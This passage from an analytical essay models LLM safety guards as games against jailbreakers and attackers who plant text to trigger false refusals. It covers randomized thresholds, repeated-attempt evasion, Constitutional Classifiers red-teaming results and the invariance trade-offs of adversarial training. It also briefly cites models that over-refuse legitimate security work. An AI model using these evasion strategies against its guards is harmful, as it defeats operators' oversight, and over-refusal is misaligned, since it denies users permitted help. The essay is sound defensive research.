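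$$5 + 6p = 7 + F - 4p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{2 + F}{10}$$

The share of strong attacks rises from 20 percent without denial to 60 percent at $F = 4$ and 100 percent at $F = 8$. Above 8, the strict threshold is worse even if every jailbreaker sends a strong attack.

| $F$ | Always strict | Always lax | Committed mix | Nash equilibrium | Share of strong attacks at the Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
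| 0 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 6.2 | 20% |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 8.6 | 60% |
| 8 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 100% |
| 10 | 17 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 100% |

At the Nash equilibrium, denial attacks change what the jailbreakers do but not how often the operator is strict. The operator is still strict half the time, because that makes the jailbreakers indifferent between their options and their payoffs haven't changed. The jailbreakers must also keep the operator indifferent between thresholds. Denial attacks make the strict threshold worse for the operator, so the jailbreakers' share of strong attacks has to rise to make that threshold worth using.

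At $F = 4$, the denial attacks raise the operator's Nash loss by 2.4, of which 2 comes directly from the guard refusing honest users and 0.4 from stronger jailbreaks. An individual jailbreaker gains nothing, since both kinds of jailbreak still earn 4 on average. But once $F$ is high enough for the operator to give up the strict threshold, every strong jailbreak gets through and earns 10, even if the jailbreakers don't coordinate with the saboteurs or know they exist.

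An experiment by Roussillon and Loiseau illustrates how quickly a defence can weaken as false positives become more expensive. They calculated how often a bank should block card payments, using the amounts of 284,807 real transactions and an invented fraudster who adapts. When wrongly blocking a payment cost the bank 0.6 percent of its value, the best strategy was to block €700 payments about 90 percent of the time. When it cost 7.4 percent, the best strategy was to block them about 10 percent of the time. The experiment didn't include denial attackers, but they would also push a bank to block less by making false positives more frequent.

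#### Denial attackers who can be deterred

So far, denial attackers in the strict-or-lax game attack whatever the operator does. If planting text takes effort, they may not bother when the threshold is usually lax. Suppose a successful denial attack is worth 10 to them and each attempt takes effort equivalent to 6. They attack only if the threshold is strict more than 60 percent of the time. Jailbreakers send weak attacks only if it is strict at least half the time. An operator who commits to being strict 51 percent of the time therefore deters denial attackers and keeps jailbreaks weak. The operator's loss is then about 6.02, the same as without denial attackers, while either fixed threshold would still give a loss of 11 at $F = 4$.

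If each attempt reduces a denial attacker's payoff by only 3, denial attackers attack whenever the threshold is strict more than 30 percent of the time, and the operator can't deter both them and strong jailbreaks. At $F = 4$, the operator's best choice is to stay strict half the time and accept the denial attacks, for a loss of 8. At $F = 8$, the same mix would give a loss of 10. Being strict 30 percent of the time reduces the loss to 8.6, because it deters denial attacks, although it allows strong jailbreaks. Jailbreakers then gain an average of 6.4 per attack instead of 4, even though no denial attack takes place.

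## Does drawing the threshold at random help?

In the strict-or-lax game, an operator who switched thresholds at random lost 6 on average instead of 7. When both attackers could shift scores without penalty, switching at random only increased the errors. Whether randomness helps depends on the operator's aim, which might be to deter strong attacks, hide the guard's boundary from attackers who search for it, or spread the risk over guards with different weaknesses. These aims rest on different assumptions, but repeated attempts weaken all of them.

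### What each reason assumes

Randomising was worthwhile in the strict-or-lax game because it deterred attackers. Deterrence works only if attackers can't see the current threshold and a failed strong attack leaves them worse off than a weak one would have. The random cut-off that Roussillon and Loiseau derived for several types of attacker also works by deterrence.

Hiding the boundary is a different aim, because it depends on what attackers don't know. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) models a spam or malware filter that draws its classifier from a probability distribution. An attacker who can't tell which classifier is in use has to alter a malicious message more heavily to be equally sure of getting it through, and heavier alterations reduce the attacker's payoff in this game. In tests on handwritten digits, spam and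 malicious PDF files, the random filters offered a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers.

The attacker can often find out what the randomness hides. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates attackers who probe a classifier that sometimes gives random answers. The random answers misled attackers who trusted them, but other attackers repeated each probe and ignored any that gave inconsistent results.

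Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100 and an attacker can steer a request's score. If the threshold is fixed, the attacker can locate it within a point in seven tries by halving the range each time. If the guard instead uses a strict threshold at random half the time and a looser one otherwise, the attacker can submit each version up to five times and treat any refusal as a sign that it scores above the strict threshold. This search takes at most 35 tries and finds the strict threshold at least 80 percent of the time. Randomness makes the search up to five times as long, which matters little if tries are free.

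Choosing at random between guards spreads the risk only if they have different weaknesses. Choosing between a strict and a lax threshold on the same score doesn't spread it, because any disguise that passes the strict one also passes the lax one.

### A random choice between two guards

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of this benefit, restated here for guards. Requests lie on a line. Half are harmless and sit at 0, and the harmful half is split evenly between −1 and +1. One guard blocks everything below −0.5, and the other blocks everything above 0.5. An attacker can move any request by up to 1 and wants to cause as many errors as possible.

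Each guard misses the harmful requests on one side, so it is wrong a quarter of the time when there is no attacker. An attacker makes either guard wrong every time. Against the guard that blocks the left side, the attacker moves harmless requests to −1, where the guard blocks them, and moves harmful ones from −1 to 0, where they pass. The harmful requests at +1 already pass.

If the operator instead picks one of the two guards at random for each request, with equal probability, harmful requests still always pass, because neither guard blocks anything at 0. But the attacker can move a harmless request to only one side, where only one of the guards blocks it. The system therefore refuses half of the harmless requests instead of all of them. This reduction in false refusals accounts for the entire drop in the worst-case error rate, from 1 to 3/4.

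The attacker has to randomise too. If it always moved harmless requests to the right, the operator could use only the guard that blocks the left side, lowering the error rate from 3/4 to 1/2. Meunier and colleagues prove that games of this kind always have at least an approximate Nash equilibrium when both sides can randomise. The operator can also do about equally well moving first or second, whereas committing first helped in the strict-or-lax game because false positives hurt the operator without benefiting the jailbreakers.

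#### A fixed guard that does as well

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) had made the stronger claim that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture has a better worst-case guarantee. Meunier and colleagues' example seems to contradict this. In that example, a deterministic guard that lets everything through is wrong only half the time, which is better than 3/4, though nobody would want to use such a guard.

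Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that some such guard always exists if there are only two possible verdicts. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the random guard blocks input $x$. For any cut-off $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, one can build a deterministic guard $h^\alpha$ that blocks $x$ whenever $h(x)$ exceeds $\alpha$. If $R$ is the error rate under the worst attack, then

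$$R(h) \ge \int_0^1 R(h^\alpha)\, d\alpha \ge \inf_\alpha R(h^\alpha)$$

So the random guard does no better than the average of these deterministic guards, and therefore no better than the best of them.

In the example, the random guard never blocks requests in the middle and blocks each request outside it with probability 1/2. The deterministic version blocks everything outside the middle if its cut-off is below 1/2, and the attacker can then make it wrong every time. If the cut-off is 1/2 or more, it blocks nothing and is wrong half the time. The average of these two error rates is 3/4, the same as the random guard's error rate.

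Randomising among guards can therefore help only if the operator has a limited choice of deterministic guards. In another example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the operator can use only guards with straight boundaries. The best one is wrong a third of the time under attack, but a random choice between two of them is wrong only a quarter of the time. They measure such gains by the *matching penny gap*, which for a given request is the share of guards the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share it could fool with a single change. The gap is always zero for guards with parallel boundaries, and the same reasoning applies to two thresholds on one score.

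The deterministic guard that replaces a random one is often a weighted vote of the same classifiers, so it has to run all of them on every request, while the random guard runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, cite low computing requirements as one attraction of random ensembles, but they note that the existing ones had proved more vulnerable than first claimed.

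It can also be hard to tell what the randomness itself contributed. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, illustrate their method with three small spam classifiers. A spammer needs to change two features of a message if any two of the three classifiers have to pass it, but three features if the operator picks a suitable pair and requires both to pass it. Requiring both of a chosen pair is also stricter than requiring any two of three, and the example doesn't separate the effect of that strictness from the effect of the random choice.

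Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out that a random threshold could deter attackers. It counts every error equally and gives attackers a fixed allowance that they have no reason to leave unused. In the strict-or-lax game, the deterministic guards it offers as alternatives are always strict, always lax, or give every request the same verdict, whereas randomizing helps by changing which attack people send. The theorem also fails with more than two verdicts, and a guard that can answer, refuse or pass a request to a weaker model has three. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that results for two classes give only limited insight into cases with more.

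### Why the operator may be tempted to stop

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study people who change their observable features to get a favourable decision from a classifier. In one example, half of the applicants are qualified. The others can imitate them, which lowers their own payoff by 0.5, and acceptance raises any applicant's payoff by 1. Every fixed rule ends up accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, so it is right half the time.

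Suppose the classifier instead accepts everyone who looks qualified and, at random, half of those who don't. Imitation now raises an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance from 50 to 100 percent. The burden of imitating exactly offsets that gain, so nobody does it. The classifier is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the others, an accuracy of 75 percent.

But once nobody imitates, appearances are reliable, and the classifier would do better by rejecting everyone who looks unqualified. Braverman and Garg prove for a wide range of costs that any random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this incentive to abandon it. Operators in the strict-or-lax game have a similar incentive once all jailbreakers send weak attacks.

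Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the features a classifier receives. If it never receives the exact features, it can't revert to using them. In one of their examples, a fixed rule with noisy features is more accurate than any fixed rule with exact ones. An operator could add noise to the guard's score and discard the exact score. Comparing a noisy score with a fixed threshold gives the same verdicts as comparing the exact score with a suitably random threshold, so it can deter attackers in the same way.

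They also count the effort that qualified people waste. In an example with scores from 1 to 100, everyone who scores at least 50 is qualified, but the classifier sets the threshold at 52 to keep out imitators. Qualified people who score 50 or 51 then have to inflate their scores as well. Honest users waste effort in much the same way when they learn to phrase ordinary questions cautiously for a strict guard.

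### Attackers who try again

Suppose jailbreakers in the strict-or-lax game can keep trying, and the operator draws a new threshold for each attempt. If the guard is strict half the time, a strong attack passes at least once in five tries with probability $1 - 0.5^5$, or 96.9 percent. With a strict share of $q$, attackers who continue until they succeed fail $q/(1-q)$ times on average and lose 2 each time. Their expected gain is

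$$10 - \frac{2q}{1-q}$$

When the threshold is strict half the time, a strong attack gains the jailbreaker 8, twice as much as a weak attack. Every jailbreaker therefore sends strong attacks and eventually succeeds. The operator loses 10 to jailbreakers and 2 to false positives, and this total of 12 is worse than always being lax.

Deterrence returns when the expected gain falls to 4, at $q = 3/4$. The operator's loss is then 6.5, compared with 7 for always being strict. (As before, the operator should be very slightly stricter than this to break the tie.)

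Even one extra attempt halves what the operator saves by randomising. Suppose attackers have two attempts and use the second for a weak attack if the first, strong one fails. Their expected gain is $10(1-q) + q(4-2) = 10 - 8q$, which is more than 4 until $q$ reaches 3/4.

How much repeated attempts matter depends on what attackers lose from each failure:

| Loss per failed attempt | Strict share needed, one attempt | Operator's loss | Strict share needed, unlimited attempts | Operator's loss |
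|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6.2 | No mix deters | 7 (always strict) |
| 2 | 50% | 6 | 75% | 6.5 |
| 6 | 37.5% | 5.75 | 50% | 6 |
| 20 | 20% | 5.4 | 23% | 5.46 |

With no penalty, an attacker can keep trying until the guard draws a lax threshold, so the operator does best to use a strict threshold every time. A jailbreaker with a free account and a script is probably close to the first row. With a large penalty, extra attempts hardly matter because few attackers would risk even one failure.

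Repeated jailbreak attempts also make the operator more vulnerable to denial attacks. If these attacks add a loss of $F$ whenever the guard is strict, the mix of thresholds needed against persistent jailbreakers gives a loss of $6.5 + 0.75F$. Once $F$ exceeds 6, the operator does better by giving up the strict threshold entirely, which gives a loss of 11. When jailbreakers had only one attempt, $F$ had to exceed 10 before this was the better choice.

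This calculation assumes that refused users don't try again. If they do, and the guard draws a new threshold each time and picks the strict one half the time, an honest request that scores between the thresholds is refused three times in a row only 12.5 percent of the time. But an AI agent may have to pass the guard at every step of a task, so a single refusal can stop it. If an attacker plants text that makes five steps in a row score between the thresholds, the guard stops the task with probability 96.9 percent. Repeated draws also help an attacker who is trying to evade the guard, because only one attempt has to pass.

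### What repeated attempts do in experiments

If a classifier labels an input correctly with probability $p$, with a new random draw each time, it labels that input correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. An attacker who keeps resubmitting the input is therefore increasingly likely to get an error. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the *nag factor*, after children who ask again until a parent gives in. If the operator draws the randomness once and keeps it, the probability stays at $p$ however often the attacker resubmits the input.

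Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing, a defence for image classifiers that adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. For a deterministic version, they used the same noise patterns every time. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture from the standard CIFAR-10 collection and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. The random version was less robust to repeated attempts at every vote size, including the 100 copies that the original defence used. A vote over 100 copies varies less between attempts than the classification of a single noisy copy, but a persistent attacker could still get some pictures misclassified.

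The deterministic version might be easier to attack in another way, because an attacker who knows the noise patterns can tailor a picture to them. Lucas and colleagues tested this with attackers who had full access to the classifier, and found the deterministic and random versions equally robust with about five or more noisy copies. This suggests the protection came from combining results from several copies. A second defence, which nudges noisy pictures back towards realistic ones, gave nearly identical results with fixed and random noise.

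The results for a third defence, DiffPure, support their argument less well. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model. It classified 88 percent of attacked pictures correctly with fresh noise each time, but only 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83 percent, and cycling through three matched the result with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise. That is fair, but some variety evidently helped, and a defence that cycles through patterns can still change its verdict when an attacker resubmits the same picture.

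Randomness also makes it harder to learn whether a defence works. Many attacks improve an input step by step, and random verdicts can hide which steps helped. A tester may then report that the defence is strong when the attack only failed to find its weaknesses. With deterministic defences, testers can check for this by searching a small region of possible inputs exhaustively. Lucas and colleagues did so for a defence called k-Winners-Take-All and found that it hid many weaknesses from a standard attack without removing them. A single run of the attack found only 63 percent of the pictures that they knew to be vulnerable in those regions, whereas the exhaustive search found 95 percent. Without the defence, the two methods found 92 and 98 percent.

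### Random defences for language models

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreak defences against attackers who had full access to three open models and their defences, and could add text to 50 harmful requests. The models refused at most 2 percent of the requests when the defence was deterministic, but 62 to 88 percent when it randomly altered the request first.

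Chen and colleagues doubt the higher figures because the attackers could add 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which should be enough to change how a safety detector reads a request. They think randomness mostly prevented the attack from finding disguises that exist. They can guarantee robustness only to much smaller changes, about two tokens on average for a detector based on GPT-4o that reads randomly altered text. Its robustness to larger changes is largely unknown.

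The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) cites a 2023 defence that picks one of several language models at random. The defence reduced attack success from 37.5 percent to zero, which is consistent with spreading risk across models, since a jailbreak that works on one often fails on another. The rate would probably rise above zero if attackers resubmitted a jailbreak until it reached a model it works on.

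In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a safety check that made a new random judgement at each attempt. On one model, it stopped 99.8 percent of single tries, but 12 of 100 harmful requests got through when attackers could try each one a hundred times.

Real attackers can also learn from each refusal, which the calculations above leave out. *FORK* (2026) trained a guardrail against attackers who had five attempts and used what earlier refusals told them. Two rounds of training reduced the attackers' average success rate from 51.0 to 32.7 percent on the cases used for training. None of these studies, including *FORK*, drew a guard's threshold at random, so the size of any deterrent effect on jailbreakers is unknown.

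### Fresh and fixed draws

An operator can stop attackers from simply resubmitting a request by drawing the threshold once and keeping it. The draw could belong to an account or to the text of a request:

| New threshold for each | Same text again | Reworded text | New account | Same text from two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | New draw | New draw | New draw | Verdicts may differ |
| Account | Same threshold | Same threshold | New draw | Verdicts may differ |
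| Request text | Same threshold | New draw | Same threshold | Same verdict |

#### One threshold per account

If each account keeps one threshold, a strong attack that fails once will always fail on that account. In the strict-or-lax game, if half the accounts are strict, the operator loses 9 to attackers who try a strong attack first and fall back on a weak one. That is better than the 12 it loses when the threshold is redrawn for each try and tries are unlimited, but still worse than always being strict.

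An attacker's first attempt reveals the account's threshold for all later ones. Suppose an attacker has ten harmful tasks. If the first strong attack passes, the account is lax and each of the ten tasks earns 10. If it fails, the attacker loses 2 and completes the other nine tasks with weak attacks. Deterring this attacker from strong attacks would require about 97 percent of accounts to be strict, which would remove almost all the savings from randomising. If the threshold were redrawn for each attempt, a 75 percent chance of a strict one would be enough for any number of tasks.

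Attackers can also open new accounts until they get one with a lax threshold, and then keep it or sell it. The money and effort needed to open an account, including any identity check, then work like the penalty for a failed attempt. If accounts are free and effortless to open, drawing a fixed threshold for each one gives little protection.

Honest users can't escape a bad draw so easily. In the example with bell-shaped scores, a guard with a threshold of 1 blocks 15.9 percent of harmless requests, and one with a threshold of 3 blocks 0.1 percent. If the operator assigned these thresholds to accounts at random, half of its customers would get permanently worse service through no fault of their own. If a saboteur planted text in a document, the guard could also block some of these customers every time they tried to read it, while their colleagues read it without trouble.

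#### One threshold per request

The operator could instead compute the threshold from the request's text with a secret key, so that the same words always get the same threshold. Attackers would then gain nothing by resubmitting an identical request, even from a new account. But changing a word produces a new draw, so an attacker who can reword a jailbreak without weakening it still has the same 96.9 percent chance of succeeding in five tries.

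Rewording also helps honest users who were wrongly refused, but those who don't think to try it will get the same refusal every time. The operator could use the same random draw for all requests with the same meaning, but would need another classifier to decide which requests those are, and attackers could try to fool that classifier too.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes another way to always give the same input the same label. The operator draws several classifiers at random in advance, then uses their majority vote for every input. This could preserve the benefit of combining different guards. But if the classifiers differ only in their threshold on a single score, the majority vote gives the same verdicts as the median threshold, so the operator ends up with one fixed threshold and no deterrence.

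There may be reasons beyond convenience to treat identical requests identically. Braverman and Garg mention legal rules that require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features. Their examples are decisions such as university admissions, which are usually more serious than a chatbot's refusal to answer a question. But if a guard refused one nurse's question about overdoses and answered a colleague's identical question, the operator would find that hard to defend to either nurse, particularly if it had to explain that the difference was deliberate.

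### Can attackers trust a mix they can't see?

Deterrence depends on how often attackers believe each threshold is used. An operator could announce that it uses the strict threshold 75 percent of the time, then quietly use the lax one more often than announced to please users. Attackers see only verdicts, so they would have to estimate the true frequencies from experience.

If the threshold is redrawn for each attempt, an attacker could estimate a half-and-half mix to within about 10 percentage points from 100 strong attempts. But anyone who makes that many has almost certainly got through already, so the people best able to check the operator's promise are those it fails to deter. Occasional attackers would have to rely on what others report. If each account keeps a fixed draw, measuring the mix takes many accounts, because a single account reveals almost nothing about it.

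If attackers have only one attempt, the operator loses little if it can't convince them, as both the strict-or-lax game and Lisý and colleagues' calculations showed. An operator that wants to be believed could let an outside auditor inspect the software that draws the thresholds, or build the noise into the guard, as Braverman and Garg's argument suggests. The promise would be hardest to keep during a denial campaign, when every strict draw produces more complaints and the operator can't see the jailbreaks that strictness deters.

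## Can one guard be robust in both directions?

Randomizing the threshold can change how attackers behave, but it doesn't change the guard's scores. To resist both kinds of attacker, a guard needs scores that still separate harmful requests from harmless ones when attackers tamper with both.

To show that a guard's ROC curve has improved, a test has to hold one error rate fixed and compare the other. Otherwise, a different operating point on the same curve can look like a better guard.

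A curve measured on ordinary traffic is also a poor guide to the curve under attack. Suppose two guards both have the bell-shaped scores of the earlier example, so that at a threshold of 2 each has a missed-harm rate and a false-refusal rate of 2.3 percent. If attackers can move one guard's scores by 0.1 in each direction, both of its error rates rise to 2.9 percent. If they can move the other guard's scores by 1.5, both of its error rates rise to 31 percent.

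Just changing the test prompts can sharply lower a guard's accuracy. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guards on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0 percent of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. Young suspects that the benchmark prompts were in the guards' training data.

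### Fewer jailbreaks with few extra refusals

The best evidence that a guard can improve on both errors comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier for requests and another for replies. They started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Language models wrote training examples for each subject, and the researchers varied these by translating and rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. The reply classifier predicts after every token whether the finished reply will be harmful, and stops the reply if the score passes the threshold.

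The researchers first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people made serious attempts, spending more than 3,000 hours in total, and none succeeded. But the prototype guard refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its threshold was far too strict for normal use.

A later version, which guarded only against chemical weapons, refused much less. Anthropic's research announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86 percent of a set of automated jailbreaks succeeded without the guard and 4.4 percent succeeded with it. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the guard raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but the increase was not statistically significant.

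Sharma and colleagues set the two thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On multi-turn conversations, for example, the guard could add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate. This resembles the defender's problem in Tondi and colleagues' Neyman-Pearson game, except that Sharma's limits applied to requests nobody had tampered with.

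The two versions differed in their subject, training and thresholds, so comparing them doesn't show how much the curve improved. Experiments that held false positives fixed are more convincing. In those experiments, larger classifiers and classifiers with more training data caught more jailbreaks. Adding examples of harmless subjects improved robustness by over 40 percent, probably because a guard that recognises harmless requests can use a lower threshold without producing more false positives.

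The improvement was uneven across subjects. The guard blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, which are much harder. The average of 0.38 points therefore greatly understates how often the guard would have blocked a professional chemist's questions. With robustness held fixed, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions.

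People also did better against the guard than the automated jailbreaks suggest. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack it for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight until the sixth day, but four people had by the end. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every question. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the guard unchanged all week.

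### A guard that reads the question with the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two weaknesses of the earlier design. Some attackers had split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Others had made the model answer in terms that seemed innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question.

Both kinds of disguise reduced the quality of the model's answers. On difficult science questions, one such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74 percent to 32 percent, and another lowered it to 49 percent. A random threshold can deter strong attacks only if disguise makes the answers worse, as it evidently does here. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce answer quality less.

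The researchers replaced the request classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the request and then checks the reply together with the request as the model writes it. In their first test, it replaced the reply classifier too. This made disguised answers easier to recognise but increased the guard's compute by half.

A *two-stage cascade* reduces the compute needed. A small classifier screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier never refuses anything by itself, so it can have a very low threshold without annoying users.

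In the final system, the first stage is a *linear probe*, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers from the main model's internal states. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's logit $z_t$ over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The averaging keeps a single odd token from causing a refusal. Training also penalised the probe heavily for being confident of harm at any point in a harmless conversation. If the probe's score passes the first threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange as well, and the verdict depends on a weighted average:

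$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works well because a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. When the probe, the classifier and the pair were each set to refuse 0.1 percent of a collection of ordinary conversations, the pair let fewer jailbreaks through than either guard alone. This is a better curve, since the false positive rate stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, though equal weights did almost as well.

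They ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the exchanges sent to that stage. In 1,736 hours of red-teaming (paid attempts to break the guard), testers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

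| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But the rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073 percent, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade refused slightly less than the final system did.

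The vulnerability rates are based on very few discoveries. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in the 198,000 attempts on the final system, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12 percent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and much effort.

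Even so, these systems are good evidence that a guard can resist most jailbreaks while refusing few ordinary requests. The refusal rate depends on the operator's priorities as well as the technology. Fable 5's guards, for example, blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

### What the refusal rates leave out

Neither paper tests attacks meant to cause refusals. Every false positive rate in them comes from ordinary requests or benchmark questions, so the results don't directly show how the guards would treat a user whose documents contain planted text.

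Planted text can greatly raise a guard's false positive rate. Llama Guard 3 blocked about 5 percent of harmless items in an ordinary benchmark, but nearly all harmless requests after Zhang, Xiong and Mao added their text. Anthropic's guards are harder to attack in this way because their weights are private. But the attack on Llama Guard 3 usually worked even without the weights, so private weights alone are weak grounds for confidence.

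The cascade probably helps against denial attackers, because planted text has to trigger the probe and then raise the combined score. An evasion attacker only needs to keep the probe's score low. But a low score from the separate classifier in the second stage doesn't always prevent a refusal. If the system refuses when the combined score is above zero, and the classifier rates a request as very likely harmless, with a score of −4, a probe score of 3.3 is still enough for a refusal.

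Some training against evasion may also make it easier for attackers to cause false refusals. Sharma and colleagues taught their request classifier to block certain kinds of disguise whatever the hidden message was. This is sensible when the sender wrote the whole request. But if a stranger wrote part of it, a harmless message disguised in one of these ways may be enough to get an honest user refused.

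### When ignoring small changes causes mistakes

Research on image classifiers found a more general problem with training against disguises. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a small change can fool a classifier. A *sensitivity* attack changes the classifier's verdict but not the right answer, while an *invariance* attack changes the right answer but not the verdict.

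The questions "How do I stop someone tracking my phone?" and "How do I start tracking someone's phone?" differ by only a few words, but the first is about self-protection and the second may be about stalking. Someone could also wrap the second question in a long story that changes nearly all of its wording but keeps its purpose. A guard that has learned to ignore changes of a few words will treat the two short questions alike, and may still miss the long version.

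Evasion and denial attackers both exploit a guard's sensitivity to changes that don't alter a request's purpose. An evasion attacker disguises a harmful request, while a denial attacker might add text to a page that someone else's honest question refers to. A guard that ignored only changes of this kind would therefore resist both attackers, but it is hard to specify which changes those are.

#### The formal result

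Let $O(x)$ be the right answer for input $x$, as people would judge it, and let $d$ be a measure of distance between inputs. Tramèr and colleagues call $d$ *aligned* with $O$ if inputs with the same answer as $x$ are always closer to $x$ than inputs with a different one:

$$O(x_1) = O(x) \ne O(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2)$$

Suppose that $d$ isn't aligned at some input $x$, and let $\varepsilon^*$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different answer. Some input with the same answer as $x$ is then farther away than $\varepsilon^*$. If training makes the classifier keep its verdict on $x$ only within a radius of $\varepsilon^*$ or less, the classifier may get that farther input wrong. If training uses a radius larger than $\varepsilon^*$, the classifier has to give the same verdict to $x$ and the nearest input with a different answer, so it gets one of them wrong.

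Finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification problem itself, because anyone who had one could classify a new input correctly from the nearest labelled example. So no simple measure, such as the number of changed pixels or words, would make a fixed radius safe in general.

The result rules out one shortcut, which is to choose a convenient measure of distance and train the guard to ignore any change within a fixed distance. It doesn't prove that a guard can't resist both attackers, because a guard that always judged requests correctly would resist both under any measure.

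#### Forty people and some altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They altered 100 digits automatically and 50 by hand, trying to turn each into a different digit, and asked 40 people what they saw. When they could change each pixel's brightness by up to 40 percent of the full range, 37 percent of the automatic alterations and 88 percent of the handmade ones led at least 70 percent of the people to agree on a new digit.

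They then tested a model whose developers had proved that it would classify at least 87 percent of the standard test digits correctly after any change of this size. It agreed with people on 63 percent of the automatically altered digits and 12 percent of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but the right answer in it was always the original label, even when the picture had become a different digit.

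Models trained to ignore larger changes agreed less with people. Ordinary tests did not reveal this because the collection contains few digits that look almost like another digit. A guard with the same problem could also score well if its test set contained only obvious cases. The models in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that often refused legitimate security work may have had a similar problem, if most of the attack-related words in their training data came from harmful requests.

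#### From images to text

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their sensitivity attack replaced words with synonyms, which should leave the answer alone. Their invariance attack replaced one word with its opposite, which should usually change it. For the language model BERT, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

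| Training method | Synonym attacks | Antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Conventional adversarial training | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Robust training with random synonyms | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced training | 25.7% | 34.3% |

The method that helped most against synonyms made the model worse at noticing antonyms, as the image results would suggest. But conventional adversarial training also helped against synonyms and left the antonym rate almost unchanged. Chen, Ji and Evans's balanced method teaches the model to treat synonyms as similar and antonyms as different. It improved on ordinary training for both synonyms and antonyms, without losing accuracy on unaltered sentences.

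So the trade-off does occur in text, but better training can reduce it. It is less clear how strong the trade-off is for guards. Chen, Ji and Evans also tried a collection of toxic comments, which is much closer to a guard's work, but dropped it because one of their attacks already succeeded almost every time, leaving no trade-off to study. People attacking guards also add whole passages, which single-word swaps imitate poorly.

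### Requests that no outside guard can recognise

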